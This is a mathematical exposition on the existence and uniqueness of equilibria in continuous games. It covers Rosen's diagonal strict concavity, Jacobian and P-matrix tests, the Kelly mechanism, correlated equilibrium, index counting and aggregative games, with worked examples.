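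Suppose, for example, that two players each choose $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ and earn $(x_i - \tfrac13)^2$ regardless of the other's choice. The first-order condition holds at 0, where the payoff has a local maximum, at $\tfrac13$, where it has its minimum, and at 1, where it has its overall maximum. The game therefore has nine quasi-Nash equilibria, of which four are local equilibria and only one, $(1,1)$, is a Nash equilibrium.

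Arefizadeh and Nedić justify the weaker concept by bounded rationality, since people who cannot search all their options may settle for the best one nearby. This is a better argument for local equilibria than for quasi-Nash equilibria, which can leave a player at the worst option. In the hider-seeker game, the pseudogradient is $(2(x-y),\ 2(x-y))$, and the quasi-Nash equilibria are all the profiles with $x = y$. The hider's payoff is zero at all of them, and any move, however small, would raise it. Kosohorská and colleagues use the same game to show that a local equilibrium may not exist.

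In that game, the gap function, which uses only slopes, is zero wherever $x = y$, even though none of these points is an equilibrium. The Nikaido–Isoda function, which is zero at any equilibrium, equals the larger of $y^2$ and $(1-y)^2$, so it is never below $\tfrac14$.

A quasi-Nash equilibrium can be shown to be a Nash equilibrium under a further condition. Arefizadeh and Nedić consider players whose strategy sets have no boundary, so each player's gradient is zero at a quasi-Nash equilibrium. They hold the other players' strategies at their quasi-Nash values and assume that the squared length of a player's gradient is at least some positive multiple of the player's shortfall from the best possible payoff. Since the gradient is zero, the shortfall must be zero too.

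On compact convex sets, the projection argument guarantees a quasi-Nash equilibrium whenever the pseudogradient is continuous, because it never uses concavity. The main result of Arefizadeh and Nedić, which first appeared in December 2025, also covers unbounded sets and does not require the game to be monotone. It uses the normal map

$$N(z) = z - \Pi(z) - v(\Pi(z)),$$

where $z$ is any point, inside or outside the set of profiles. If $N(z) = 0$, the profile $\Pi(z)$ solves the variational inequality. Suppose that $N(z)$ grows without limit as $z$ moves away in any direction, and that the matrix of its derivatives is invertible wherever $N(z)$ is not zero. Where $N$ has a kink, this must hold for every limit of nearby derivative matrices and every average of those limits. Then a solution exists.

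The proof minimises the squared length of $N(z)$, which has a minimum because $N$ grows without limit. If $N$ were not zero at the minimum, some derivative matrix $M$ would satisfy $M^{\top}N = 0$, which is impossible if $M$ is invertible. The proof also works when $M$ is not invertible, as long as $M^{\top}N = 0$ cannot hold where $N$ is nonzero.

The growth condition fails in the earlier game that has no equilibrium, in which two players choose non-negative numbers and each wants to be one unit above the other. When both choose $t$, the pseudogradient is $(2,2)$ no matter how large $t$ is, so $N$ stays at $(-2,-2)$.

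In Arefizadeh and Nedić's own example, two players choose non-negative numbers and pay costs of

$$\tfrac12x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 3x_1x_2 + \tfrac12x_2^2.$$

The weaker form of the theorem applies to this example, but two older conditions on the derivatives of the pseudogradient do not. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, which is easy to find without any theorem because zero minimizes each player's cost whatever the other does. Each player's cost is also convex in that player's own choice, so the example does not test the theorem in games where quasi-Nash and Nash equilibria differ. The older conditions could not be used in such games because, as Arefizadeh and Nedić prove, both imply that each player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own strategy.

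Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues designed an algorithm, STON'R, for two-player zero-sum games. In a June 2026 paper, Kosohorská and colleagues extend its convergence proof to finding a quasi-Nash equilibrium in games with any number of players and any smooth payoffs. Strategy sets must be boxes, or sets that a suitable transformation can turn into boxes. The algorithm starts with every number at its lower limit and makes the first-order conditions hold one at a time. While it works on one condition, it follows a curve along which the slopes already at zero stay there. If the curve reaches the edge of the box, or a condition that held at an edge is about to fail, the algorithm changes which slopes it holds at zero and continues, sometimes returning to an earlier condition. The proof assumes that the pseudogradient and its derivatives change at bounded rates, that the curve always has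 a unique direction and that no two of these events coincide.

In Example A with two players, the algorithm first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 6, where player 1's slope reaches zero. It then raises $x_2$ and lowers $x_1$ along player 1's best-response line, $x_1 = 6 - x_2/2$, until player 2's slope is also zero, at $(4,4)$. In Example B it raises $x_1$ to 1 and stops at $(1,0)$, without finding the other two equilibria. In the hider-seeker game, the hider starts where the seeker is looking, at $(0,0)$, and both slopes are already zero there, so the algorithm stops immediately.

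## Uniqueness proofs from diagonal strict concavity

Example B has three equilibria even though each transmitter's payoff is strictly concave in its own power. A game with strict concavity in each player's own strategy can even have infinitely many equilibria. Suppose two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$ and both earn $-(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The only best response is to match the other player, so every pair $(t,t)$ is an equilibrium. A condition that rules out a second equilibrium must also restrict how the slope of a player's payoff in its own strategy changes when the others move.

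### Rosen's condition

Rosen gave such a condition in 1965. Assign each player a positive weight $r_i$. A game is diagonally strictly concave if, for some choice of weights,

$$\sum_i r_i\,\langle \nabla_i u_i(x) - \nabla_i u_i(y),\ x_i - y_i\rangle < 0 \quad \text{for every two distinct profiles } x \text{ and } y.$$

With one player, this means the slope falls along every line, which is ordinary strict concavity. With several players, when the profile moves, the weighted slopes must on balance change in the opposite direction. Rosen's abstract calls these games "strictly concave". The matching game is not one of them, because all its slopes are zero at both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so the sum for this pair is zero whatever the weights.

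**Theorem (Rosen).** Suppose a concave game has separate strategy sets and each player's payoff gradient $\nabla_i u_i$ is continuous. If the game is diagonally strictly concave for some positive weights, it has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium exists because the game is concave. To show that there is no other, suppose that $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria. Player $i$'s first-order conditions at $x$ and at $y$ give

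$$\langle \nabla_i u_i(x),\ y_i - x_i\rangle \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \nabla_i u_i(y),\ x_i - y_i\rangle \le 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\langle \nabla_i u_i(x) - \nabla_i u_i(y),\ x_i - y_i\rangle \ge 0.$$

If we multiply each player's inequality by $r_i$ and add over the players, the total is at least zero. Diagonal strict concavity makes this total negative unless $x = y$, so the two equilibria are the same.

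Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) point out in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium* that this half of the proof does not need bounded strategy sets. But without them, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, a game with a single player who chooses $x$ in $[0,\infty)$ and earns $-e^{-x}$ satisfies Rosen's condition but has no equilibrium, because the player can always earn more by choosing a larger $x$.

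*Correlated equilibrium and concave games* (Ui, 2007) shows that diagonal strict concavity implies that each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own strategy. If $x$ and $y$ differ only in player $i$'s strategy, only player $i$'s term remains in the condition's sum, so the slope of $u_i$ must fall along every line in $X_i$.

The weights allow for payoffs in different units, since multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number does not change the best responses. Suppose that on $[0,1]$ the payoffs are $u_1 = 6x_1x_2 - x_1^2$ and $u_2 = -x_2^2$. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between two profiles, Rosen's sum with equal weights is $-2d_1^2 + 6d_1d_2 - 2d_2^2$, which is positive at $d_1 = d_2 = 1$. With weights 1 and 3 it is

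$$-2d_1^2 + 6d_1d_2 - 6d_2^2 = -2\left(d_1 - \tfrac32 d_2\right)^2 - \tfrac32 d_2^2,$$

which is negative unless both differences are zero. The only equilibrium is therefore $(0,0)$.

Ui went further and let each player's weight vary with that player's own strategy. The uniqueness proof is the same, because multiplying a slope by a positive number does not change its sign. This version covers some payoffs that are not concave. For example, in a game with a single player, the payoff $e^x$ on $[0,1]$ has a rising slope, but multiplying that slope by the weight $e^{-2x}$ gives $e^{-x}$, which falls.

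### The Jacobian test

Checking every pair of profiles is rarely practical. If payoffs have continuous second derivatives, we can instead check the Jacobian $J_r(x)$ of the weighted pseudogradient, the matrix of its derivatives, at each profile $x$. When each player's strategy is a single number, the entry of $J_r(x)$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $r_i\,\partial^2 u_i/\partial x_i\partial x_j$.

**Jacobian test.** If $J_r(x) + J_r(x)^{\top}$ is negative definite at every profile, the game is diagonally strictly concave with weights $r$.

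A symmetric matrix $M$ is negative definite if $z^{\top}Mz < 0$ for every non-zero vector $z$, or equivalently if all its eigenvalues are negative. To see why the test works, let $d = x - y$. Along the straight line from $y$ to $x$, the inner product of $d$ with the weighted pseudogradient changes at the rate $d^{\top}J_r d$, which is half of $d^{\top}(J_r + J_r^{\top})d$ and therefore negative. So the inner product is smaller at $x$ than at $y$, which is Rosen's condition.

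In Example A with $n$ players and equal weights, $J$ has $-2$ on the diagonal and $-1$ everywhere else, so

$$z^{\top}Jz = -(z_1^2 + \dots + z_n^2) - (z_1 + \dots + z_n)^2.$$

This is negative for every non-zero $z$. The eigenvalue is $-(n+1)$ when all players change their effort by the same amount, and $-1$ when the changes leave total effort the same. The test therefore succeeds for every $n$.

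We already showed that Example A has one equilibrium by solving for it, but the test also works when the equations are harder to solve. For example, if we add a different smooth convex cost of effort for each player, the costs can only lower the diagonal entries, so the equilibrium remains unique.

In Example B the matrix is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & -4\\ -4 & -2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-6$ and $2$. The positive eigenvalue belongs to the direction $(1,-1)$, in which one transmitter raises its power and the other lowers it. Moving in this direction from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ leads to the two corner equilibria. No other weights can help, since the theorem would then rule out two of the three equilibria.

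If we replace the interference rate of 4 in Example B by a positive number $c$, the eigenvalues are $-2-c$ and $-2+c$. For $c < 2$, the test succeeds and there is one equilibrium. At $c = 2$, the two best-response lines coincide, and every profile on the segment between $(\tfrac12, 1)$ and $(1, \tfrac12)$ is an equilibrium. For $c > 2$, there are three equilibria. In this family, the test succeeds exactly when the equilibrium is unique.

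The second-derivative condition can fail even when the equilibrium is unique. For example, if a single player has the strictly concave payoff $-x^4$ on $[-1,1]$, the unique equilibrium is $x = 0$, where the second derivative is zero.

### Goodman's conditions and zero-sum games

Goodman (1980), in *A Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points*, gave conditions that are often easier to check because they treat each kind of curvature separately. A game is diagonally strictly concave if

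- each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own strategy,
- each payoff is convex in the other players' strategies taken together, and
- the sum of the payoffs is concave in the whole profile.

For smooth payoffs, the reason is an identity between matrices. Let $H_i$ contain all the second derivatives of $u_i$. Let $O_i$ keep only the entries for player $i$'s own strategy and $E_i$ only those for the other players' strategies, with zeros elsewhere. With equal weights,

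$$J + J^{\top} = \sum_i H_i + \sum_i O_i - \sum_i E_i.$$

The first term of $z^{\top}(J+J^{\top})z$ is at most zero because the sum of the payoffs is concave, and the last is at most zero because each payoff is convex in the others' strategies. If the matrix of second derivatives in each player's own strategy is negative definite, the middle term is negative for every nonzero $z$, and so is the whole expression.

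Example A meets all three conditions. Its total payoff is $X(12 - X)$, which is concave, and each payoff is linear, and therefore convex, in the others' efforts. In Example B the total payoff is not concave. In the matching game the total payoff is concave, but each player's payoff is concave rather than convex in the other player's choice.

Goodman's conditions can fail for reasons that do not affect the equilibria. If we added $-5x_2^2$ to player 1's payoff in Example A, the payoff would no longer be convex in $x_2$. But player 1 does not control $x_2$, so the best responses and the Jacobian would stay the same, and the Jacobian test would still succeed.

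In two-player zero-sum games, the interaction between the players drops out of the Jacobian test. Since $u_2 = -u_1$, the mixed derivatives of the two payoffs cancel under equal weights. When each strategy is a single number, this leaves

$$J + J^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\,\partial^2u_1/\partial x_1^2 & 0\\ 0 & -2\,\partial^2u_1/\partial x_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A two-player zero-sum game passes Rosen's test for diagonal strict concavity if each player's payoff has a negative second derivative in that player's own strategy. For instance, the game with $u_1 = -x_1^2 + 100x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ and $u_2 = -u_1$ passes, however large the coefficient on $x_1x_2$. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) compares this condition with Rosen's test for a wider class of games, in which each player's payoff may also include any function of the opponent's strategy alone.

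In 1960, Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz studied a version with many players in which, for any group of players, the group's total payoff minus everyone else's is concave in the group's strategies and convex in the others'. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, note that the strict form of these games is also diagonally strictly concave.

### How the classes of games are related

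The names of these classes vary between papers. Ui uses "strictly monotone" for Rosen's inequality, while *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for games that pass the Jacobian test with equal weights. The table uses the second meaning and assumes compact convex strategy sets and smooth payoffs.

| Class | Defining condition | Equilibria | A game in the class but not in the next one |
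|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | Each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy | At least one | Example B |
| Monotone | Rosen's sum with equal weights is never positive | One or infinitely many | The matching game |
| Diagonally strictly concave, equal weights | Rosen's sum is negative for every two distinct profiles | Exactly one | A single player who earns $-x^4$ on $[-1,1]$ |
| Strictly monotone | $J + J^{\top}$ is negative definite at every profile | Exactly one | |

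Each class contains the next. The least obvious inclusion is that every monotone game is concave, which follows from comparing profiles that differ in only one player's strategy.

A monotone game with more than one equilibrium has infinitely many. Its equilibria are the Minty solutions, the profiles $x^*$ with $\langle v(x), x - x^*\rangle \le 0$ for every profile $x$. For each $x$ this inequality is linear in $x^*$, so if two profiles satisfy it, every profile on the segment between them does too. In the matching game, this segment runs from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$.

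A game that is diagonally strictly concave with unequal weights need not be monotone. In one example, the first player's payoff is $u_1 = 6x_1x_2 - x_1^2$, and the game becomes monotone if we multiply the second player's payoff by 3.

### The Kelly mechanism

A well-known auction shows that the equilibrium can be unique even though Rosen's test fails. Several players want shares of a divisible good, such as the capacity of a communication link. Player $i$ submits a bid $b_i \ge 0$, pays it, and receives a share of the good in proportion to it:

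$$\beta_i = \frac{b_i}{b_1 + \dots + b_n}, \qquad V_i(b) = U_i(\beta_i) - b_i.$$

The function $U_i$ measures the value of the share to player $i$. It is concave, strictly increasing and continuously differentiable. If everyone bids zero, nobody gets anything.

The mechanism is named after Frank Kelly, who proposed it in 1997 for players who take the price as given. In the game here, players know that their bids affect the price. Bruce Hajek and G. Gopalakrishnan, and later Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis, proved that this game has a unique equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis also showed that the total value of the shares can be up to 25% below the maximum.

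For two players with $U_i(\beta_i) = \beta_i$, the matrix in Rosen's test is

$$J_r + J_r^{\top} = \frac{1}{(b_1+b_2)^3}\begin{pmatrix} -4r_1b_2 & (r_1-r_2)(b_1-b_2)\\ (r_1-r_2)(b_1-b_2) & -4r_2b_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $b_2 = 0$ and $b_1 > 0$, the upper-left entry is zero, so the matrix is not negative definite for any weights. Altman and colleagues left open whether some weights might still satisfy Rosen's condition. The answer depends on whether bids of zero are allowed.

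If both bids are positive and the weights are equal, the off-diagonal entries vanish and the matrix is negative definite, so Rosen's condition holds among positive bids. Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel (2019), in *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium*, reach the same conclusion from Goodman's conditions. They study the Tullock contest, in which each player's chance of winning a prize is proportional to their effort. Its simplest version has exactly these payoffs.

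If bids of zero are allowed, no weights satisfy Rosen's condition. Against a bid of zero, any positive bid $b_1$ wins the whole good and earns $1 - b_1$. This payoff is linear in $b_1$, but the condition requires it to be strictly concave.

Zero bids can't simply be excluded, because a player who places little value on the good may bid zero in equilibrium. Altman and colleagues instead generalised the condition. For strategies that are single non-negative numbers, choose a non-negative function $T$ of the profile and require that

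$$\sum_i r_i\left(\frac{b_i}{T(b)} - \frac{b_i'}{T(b')}\right)\left(T(b)\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial b_i}(b) - T(b')\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial b_i}(b')\right) < 0$$

whenever the rescaled profiles $b/T(b)$ and $b'/T(b')$ differ. If $T$ is always 1, this is Rosen's condition. If $T$ is positive at every equilibrium, any two equilibria have the same rescaled profile.

The proof is close to Rosen's. At an equilibrium, each player's slope is zero if the bid is positive and at most zero if the bid is zero, so the product of bid and slope is always zero. When we multiply out the sum for two equilibria, the only terms left are the negatives of a player's bid in one equilibrium times the same player's slope in the other, each multiplied by a positive factor. None of these terms can be negative, so the sum cannot be negative.

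In the Kelly mechanism, let $T$ be the total of the bids, so that the rescaled bids are the shares. Then

$$T\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial b_i} = (1-\beta_i)\,U_i'(\beta_i) - T.$$

With equal weights, the last term contributes $-(T - T')\sum_i(\beta_i - \beta_i')$, which is zero because the shares add up to one. The remaining function, $(1-\beta_i)U_i'(\beta_i)$, falls as the share rises, so the sum is negative for any two different lists of shares, and the equilibrium shares are unique. The bids are unique too, because the slope is zero for any player with a positive bid, which gives $T = (1-\beta_i)U_i'(\beta_i)$.

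Suppose, for example, that the whole good is worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and that value is proportional to the share. Then $T = 2(1-\beta_1) = 1 - \beta_2$. The shares $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are therefore $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$, the total bid $T$ is $\tfrac23$, and the individual bids are $\tfrac49$ and $\tfrac29$.

Altman and colleagues cite Rosen's theorem for existence, but it requires continuous payoffs, and here the shares jump when all bids fall to zero. We can instead prove existence by maximising $\sum_i W_i(\beta_i)$ over all lists of shares, where $W_i$ is a function with slope $(1-\beta_i)U_i'(\beta_i)$. At the maximum, the players with positive shares all have the same slope, and nobody else's slope is higher. If one player held the whole good, that player's slope would be zero and everyone else's positive, so at least two players have positive shares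 and their common slope $T$ is positive. The bids $b_i = T\beta_i$ then satisfy every player's first-order condition. Because at least two bids are positive, each payoff is concave in the player's own bid, so the bids form an equilibrium.

A fixed positive quantity in the denominator removes the difficulty with zero bids. In *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, players divide fixed budgets among projects, and each project already has a baseline investment $b_i > 0$ from outside the game. If $a_i$ is the scale of project $i$'s return and $R$ the total of the players' budgets, Rosen's sum with equal weights is at most $-\mu\|x-y\|^2$, where

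$$\mu = \min_i \frac{a_ib_i}{(b_i + R)^3}.$$

For example, $\mu = \tfrac18$ with a single project and $a_1 = b_1 = R = 1$. This bound shrinks to zero as the baseline does.

### Checking the conditions by computer

In Examples A and B the payoffs are quadratic, so the Jacobian is the same at every profile and we need to find its eigenvalues only once. With other payoffs the Jacobian varies, and the test's condition must hold at each of infinitely many profiles.

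Leon and colleagues studied games in which payoffs are polynomials and strategy sets are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. They showed that if some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own strategy, deciding whether the game is concave is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether it is monotone. Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time. Their proof builds on earlier results that deciding whether a polynomial is convex is NP-hard, even for cubic polynomials on a box.

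They also gave a method that certifies most monotone games. A game is monotone if $-z^{\top}(J + J^{\top})z$ is never negative, for any feasible profile and any vector $z$ of length one. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and computers can search for such a sum efficiently if its degree is limited. Example A has a certificate of this kind. Its expression is twice

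$$z_1^2 + \dots + z_n^2 + (z_1 + \dots + z_n)^2.$$

In general, the search also uses the constraints that define the strategy sets. Each level limits the degree, and a computer solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem, to find an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $\tfrac12(J+J^{\top})$ over all profiles. Higher levels never give a worse bound, and under a mild condition on the strategy sets the bounds converge to the true value. A game is strictly monotone exactly when the bound is negative at some finite level.

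This covers almost all monotone games. If we describe a game by the coefficients of its payoff polynomials, the set of games of a given degree that are monotone but not strictly monotone has zero volume. The matching game is one exception. Leon and colleagues proved the corresponding results for concave games.

But the required level may be very high, and nobody knows it in advance, so a positive bound at one level can mean either that the game is not monotone or that the level is too low. Computation time also grows quickly. Leon and colleagues' programs took about 0.05 seconds or less for two small games with payoffs of degree four and five, but 37.5 seconds for one with payoffs of degree eight.

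The same method can take a game that is not monotone and find the nearest game it can certify as monotone. Leon and colleagues tried this on a zero-sum game in which one player forgets earlier moves and no Nash equilibrium exists. The game is not monotone because that player's payoff contains the term $10x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both the player's own choices. The program removed this term but also lowered all the other coefficients by 10, reversing the sign of some. It measures distance by the largest change in any coefficient, so these extra changes did not increase the distance. Removing only the $x_1x_2$ term would have given a monotone game at the same distance.

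### Correlated equilibrium

Rosen's condition also rules out equilibria that rely on a mediator. Suppose a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known lottery and privately tells each player only their own strategy. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no player can gain on average by departing from the recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is a special case in which the recommendations are independent.

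Example B has correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria. The mediator can toss a coin and recommend either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. A transmitter told to use full power knows that the other is silent, and one told to be silent knows that the other is using full power, so both follow the recommendation. Each earns 1 on average, compared with $\tfrac14$ in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

In *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997), Abraham Neyman proved that a game with compact convex strategy sets and a smooth, strictly concave potential has only one correlated equilibrium. Example A is such a game. Ui extended the result to every game with compact strategy sets that meets Rosen's condition, whether or not it has a potential. In these games, the only correlated equilibrium assigns probability 1 to the unique Nash equilibrium $x^*$.

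Ui's proof considers a small move towards $x^*$. Rosen's condition for $x$ and $x^*$, combined with the first-order conditions at $x^*$, gives

$$\sum_i r_i\,\langle \nabla_iu_i(x),\ x_i^* - x_i\rangle > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \ne x^*.$$

If a lottery sometimes recommends a profile other than $x^*$, the average of this sum over the lottery is positive, so at least one player's term has a positive average. That player can gain by always moving a small fraction of the way from the recommended strategy to $x_i^*$. The player can do this without knowing what the mediator told the others, so the lottery is not a correlated equilibrium.

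Ui's theorem does not cover the Tullock contest because the contest's payoffs are not smooth at zero effort. Einy and colleagues proved separately that its Nash equilibrium is also its only correlated equilibrium. They also showed that, under some continuity conditions on the payoffs, a Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium exactly when it is "strongly robust" to small errors in the model. This means that if each player is very likely to know that their payoffs are those in the model, every equilibrium of the true game leads to nearly the same behaviour as the predicted one.

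Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) study uniqueness when players must decide whether to delegate their choice to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, before they hear its recommendation. Players then have fewer ways to deviate, so more lotteries can be equilibria and uniqueness is an even stronger requirement. Ui's argument does not carry over, because it uses a small move from the recommendation towards $x_i^*$, which players cannot make without knowing the recommendation. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg characterise the games with a single equilibrium of this kind, and use the result to derive new conditions for a unique correlated or Nash equilibrium.

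## Uniqueness proofs from contraction, index counting and aggregation

Rosen's condition is sufficient for a unique equilibrium but not necessary. Other uniqueness proofs measure how strongly the players react to one another, give each equilibrium a sign and add up the signs, or reduce the game to one equation for the total of the players' strategies.

### Contraction

Suppose each player chooses a number from a closed interval and payoffs have continuous second derivatives. The contraction test requires that, for every player $i$ and at every profile,

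$$\sum_{j \ne i} \left|\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right| < -\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The left side is the other players' combined influence on the slope of player $i$'s payoff, and the right side is player $i$'s own influence. A game that satisfies this inequality has a "dominant diagonal", because the diagonal entry in each row of the Jacobian outweighs the other entries combined.

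If player $j$ moves a little, player $i$'s best response moves by the ratio of the two derivatives times that amount, or by less if it is at the edge of the interval. The ratios add up to less than one at every profile, so by compactness their sum never exceeds some $q < 1$. So if no opponent moves by more than $d$, the best response moves by at most $qd$. Suppose there are two equilibria, and let $d$ be the largest difference between any player's strategies in them. Each equilibrium strategy is a best response, so $d \le qd$, which is possible only if $d = 0$.

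In Example A, each opponent's influence is 1 and a player's own is 2, so the test requires $n - 1 < 2$. It works for two players and fails for three or more, although the equilibrium is still unique. With three or more players, no other measure of distance makes the best-response map a contraction. Everyone's best response is 6 hours if nobody fishes and zero if everybody fishes 6 hours, so the best responses to these two profiles are exactly as far apart as the profiles themselves. The test fails because it uses absolute values, which leave out that more fishing by others always makes a player fish less.

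Changing the units sometimes makes the test succeed. In the game with $u_1 = 6x_1x_2 - x_1^2$ and $u_2 = -x_2^2$, player 1's marginal payoff is $6x_2 - 2x_1$. The test fails because the coefficient on $x_2$ is larger in size than the coefficient on $x_1$. If we measure $x_1$ in units four times as large, player 1's best response moves by $\tfrac34$ of a unit for each unit of $x_2$, and the test succeeds.

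*Existence and Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium* applies the contraction approach to firms that choose how much to produce. It describes the equilibrium in terms of marginal costs, which is useful if firms can spend money to change those costs before choosing output.

### P-matrices

A principal minor of a matrix is the determinant of the submatrix left after deleting any set of rows and the matching columns. A P-matrix is one whose principal minors are all positive. David Gale and Hukukane Nikaido showed in 1965 that a smooth map on a box is one-to-one if its Jacobian is a P-matrix everywhere. For games, the condition applies to $-J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the pseudogradient $v$.

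**P-matrix test.** If each player chooses a number from a closed interval and $-J(x)$ is a P-matrix at every profile, the game has at most one equilibrium.

The condition implies that for any two distinct profiles $x$ and $y$, at least one player has $(v_i(x) - v_i(y))(x_i - y_i) < 0$. But if both profiles are equilibria, the first-order conditions make this product zero or positive for every player. Rosen's proof also uses these products, but his condition requires their weighted sum to be negative.

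In Example A, $-J$ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Deleting players leaves a smaller matrix of the same form, and the determinant for $k$ players is $k + 1$, so the test succeeds for every $n$. In Example B, the full determinant is $2 \cdot 2 - 4 \cdot 4 = -12$, so the test fails.

How does this differ from negative definiteness? Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, recall an equivalent definition. A matrix $A$ is a P-matrix exactly when, for every non-zero vector $w$, there are positive weights $h_i$ with

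$$\sum_i h_i\, w_i\, (Aw)_i > 0.$$

The weights may depend on $w$, whereas the Jacobian test for diagonal strict concavity uses the same weights for every $w$. If the matrix is symmetric, as in a game with a potential, it is a P-matrix exactly when it is positive definite.

The two tests can disagree once there are three players. Suppose three factories stand around a lake whose current carries each one's waste to the next. Each chooses an output in $[0,1]$ and earns

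$$u_i = x_i(1 - 3x_{i-1}) - \tfrac12x_i^2,$$

where $x_{i-1}$ is the output of the factory upstream, and factory 3 is upstream of factory 1. Then

$$-J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 3\\ 3 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its one- and two-factory minors are all 1 and its determinant is 28, so there is only one equilibrium, with every output at $\tfrac14$. But Rosen's condition fails with equal weights, because his sum is positive when one factory raises output and another lowers it by the same amount. Unequal weights fail too. If some set of them worked, then by symmetry it would still work when rotated around the circle, and so would the sum of the three rotations, which has equal weights.

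### Index counting

For index counting, suppose that every player always has a single best response and that it varies continuously. Let $B(x)$ be the profile of best responses to $x$, and let $DB$ be its matrix of derivatives. An equilibrium is regular if $B$ is differentiable there and $\det(I - DB)$ is not zero, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Its index is $+1$ if this determinant is positive and $-1$ if it is negative.

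**Index theorem.** If strategy sets are compact and convex and every equilibrium is regular, the indices add up to $+1$.

In one dimension, the graph used earlier for Brouwer's theorem shows this, because it must cross the diagonal downwards once more than upwards. A downward crossing has a slope below 1 and an index of $+1$, while an upward crossing has an index of $-1$.

In Example B, the best responses near the corner $(1,0)$ are constant. The first transmitter stays at full power and the second stays silent, even if the other's power changes slightly. So $DB = 0$, the determinant is 1 and the index is $+1$. The same is true at $(0,1)$. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ both best responses have slope $-2$, which gives

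$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = -3$$

and an index of $-1$. The sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Even without solving for the corners, the negative index at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ would tell us that there are other equilibria.

If every equilibrium has index $+1$, there can be only one. Conversely, a unique regular equilibrium must have index $+1$. For regular games, the index test is therefore necessary and sufficient for uniqueness, while the contraction and P-matrix tests are only sufficient. To apply the index test, we need the sign of the determinant at every equilibrium without knowing where the equilibria are. The usual approach is to use the first-order conditions to show that the determinant is positive wherever they hold.

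If each payoff has negative curvature in the player's own strategy, $\det(-J)$ has the same sign as $\det(I - DB)$ at equilibria inside the strategy sets. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness* (Hefti, 2014) uses the $\det(-J)$ version, which requires the pseudogradient to point inwards everywhere on the boundary. Example B violates this requirement because its pseudogradient points out of the square at $(1,0)$, and counting only its interior equilibrium would give a total of $-1$. Hefti also proves that if every equilibrium is stable under one of several standard adjustment processes, each has index $+1$ and so there is only one equilibrium, though a unique equilibrium need not be stable.

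Hefti (2017), in *Equilibria in symmetric games*, proposes a simpler method for games in which all players are alike, which is to treat symmetric and asymmetric equilibria separately. If $(a,b)$ is an asymmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game, so is $(b,a)$, and the line between these points has slope $-1$. By the mean value theorem, a smooth best-response curve through both points must have slope $-1$ somewhere between them. So if the slope is always above $-1$, there are no asymmetric equilibria. With more players, the same argument applies to any two of them while the others' strategies stay fixed.

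In Example A the best response has slope $-\tfrac12$ with respect to one opponent, so every equilibrium is symmetric, whatever the number of players. If all the opponents fish $t$ hours, the best response never rises with $t$, so it equals $t$ at only one value of $t$, and the equilibrium is unique. In Example B the slope is $-2$, which is steep enough to allow the two corner equilibria.

### Aggregative games

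In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and the total of all strategies. We can guess the total $X$, work out what each player would choose if that were the total, and check whether the choices add up to $X$. Reinhard Selten and Ferenc Szidarovszky independently developed this method in 1970.

In Example A, a player who fishes in equilibrium must have $x_i = 12 - X$, and one who does not fish needs $X \ge 12$. The efforts consistent with $X$ therefore add up to the guess when

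$$n\max(0,\ 12 - X) = X.$$

The left side never rises as $X$ grows, while the right side strictly increases, so they are equal at exactly one point, $X = 12n/(n+1)$. With three players the total is 9 hours, or 3 hours each.

The players need not be alike. Suppose an hour of fishing costs the three players 0, 3 and 9. Their efforts are now $12 - X$, $9 - X$ and $3 - X$, or zero where these are negative, and they add up to $X$ only at $X = 7$. The players fish 5, 2 and 0 hours, so the method also determines which players don't fish.

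*Equilibrium Uniqueness Results for Cournot Oligopolies Revisited*, by von Mouche and Quartieri, gives a short proof of a more general result, which improves on one by Luis Corchón. Let $t_i(x_i, X)$ be the slope of player $i$'s payoff in their own strategy, written in terms of that strategy and the total. If $t_i$ falls strictly as $x_i$ rises and never rises with $X$, there is at most one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, $a$ and $b$, with the total in $b$ at least as large as in $a$. Some player $j$ would then choose more in $b$ than in $a$, and so have a lower slope in $b$. But $j$ could have chosen more in $a$, so the slope there is at most zero, and could have chosen less in $b$, so the slope there is at least zero, which is a contradiction.

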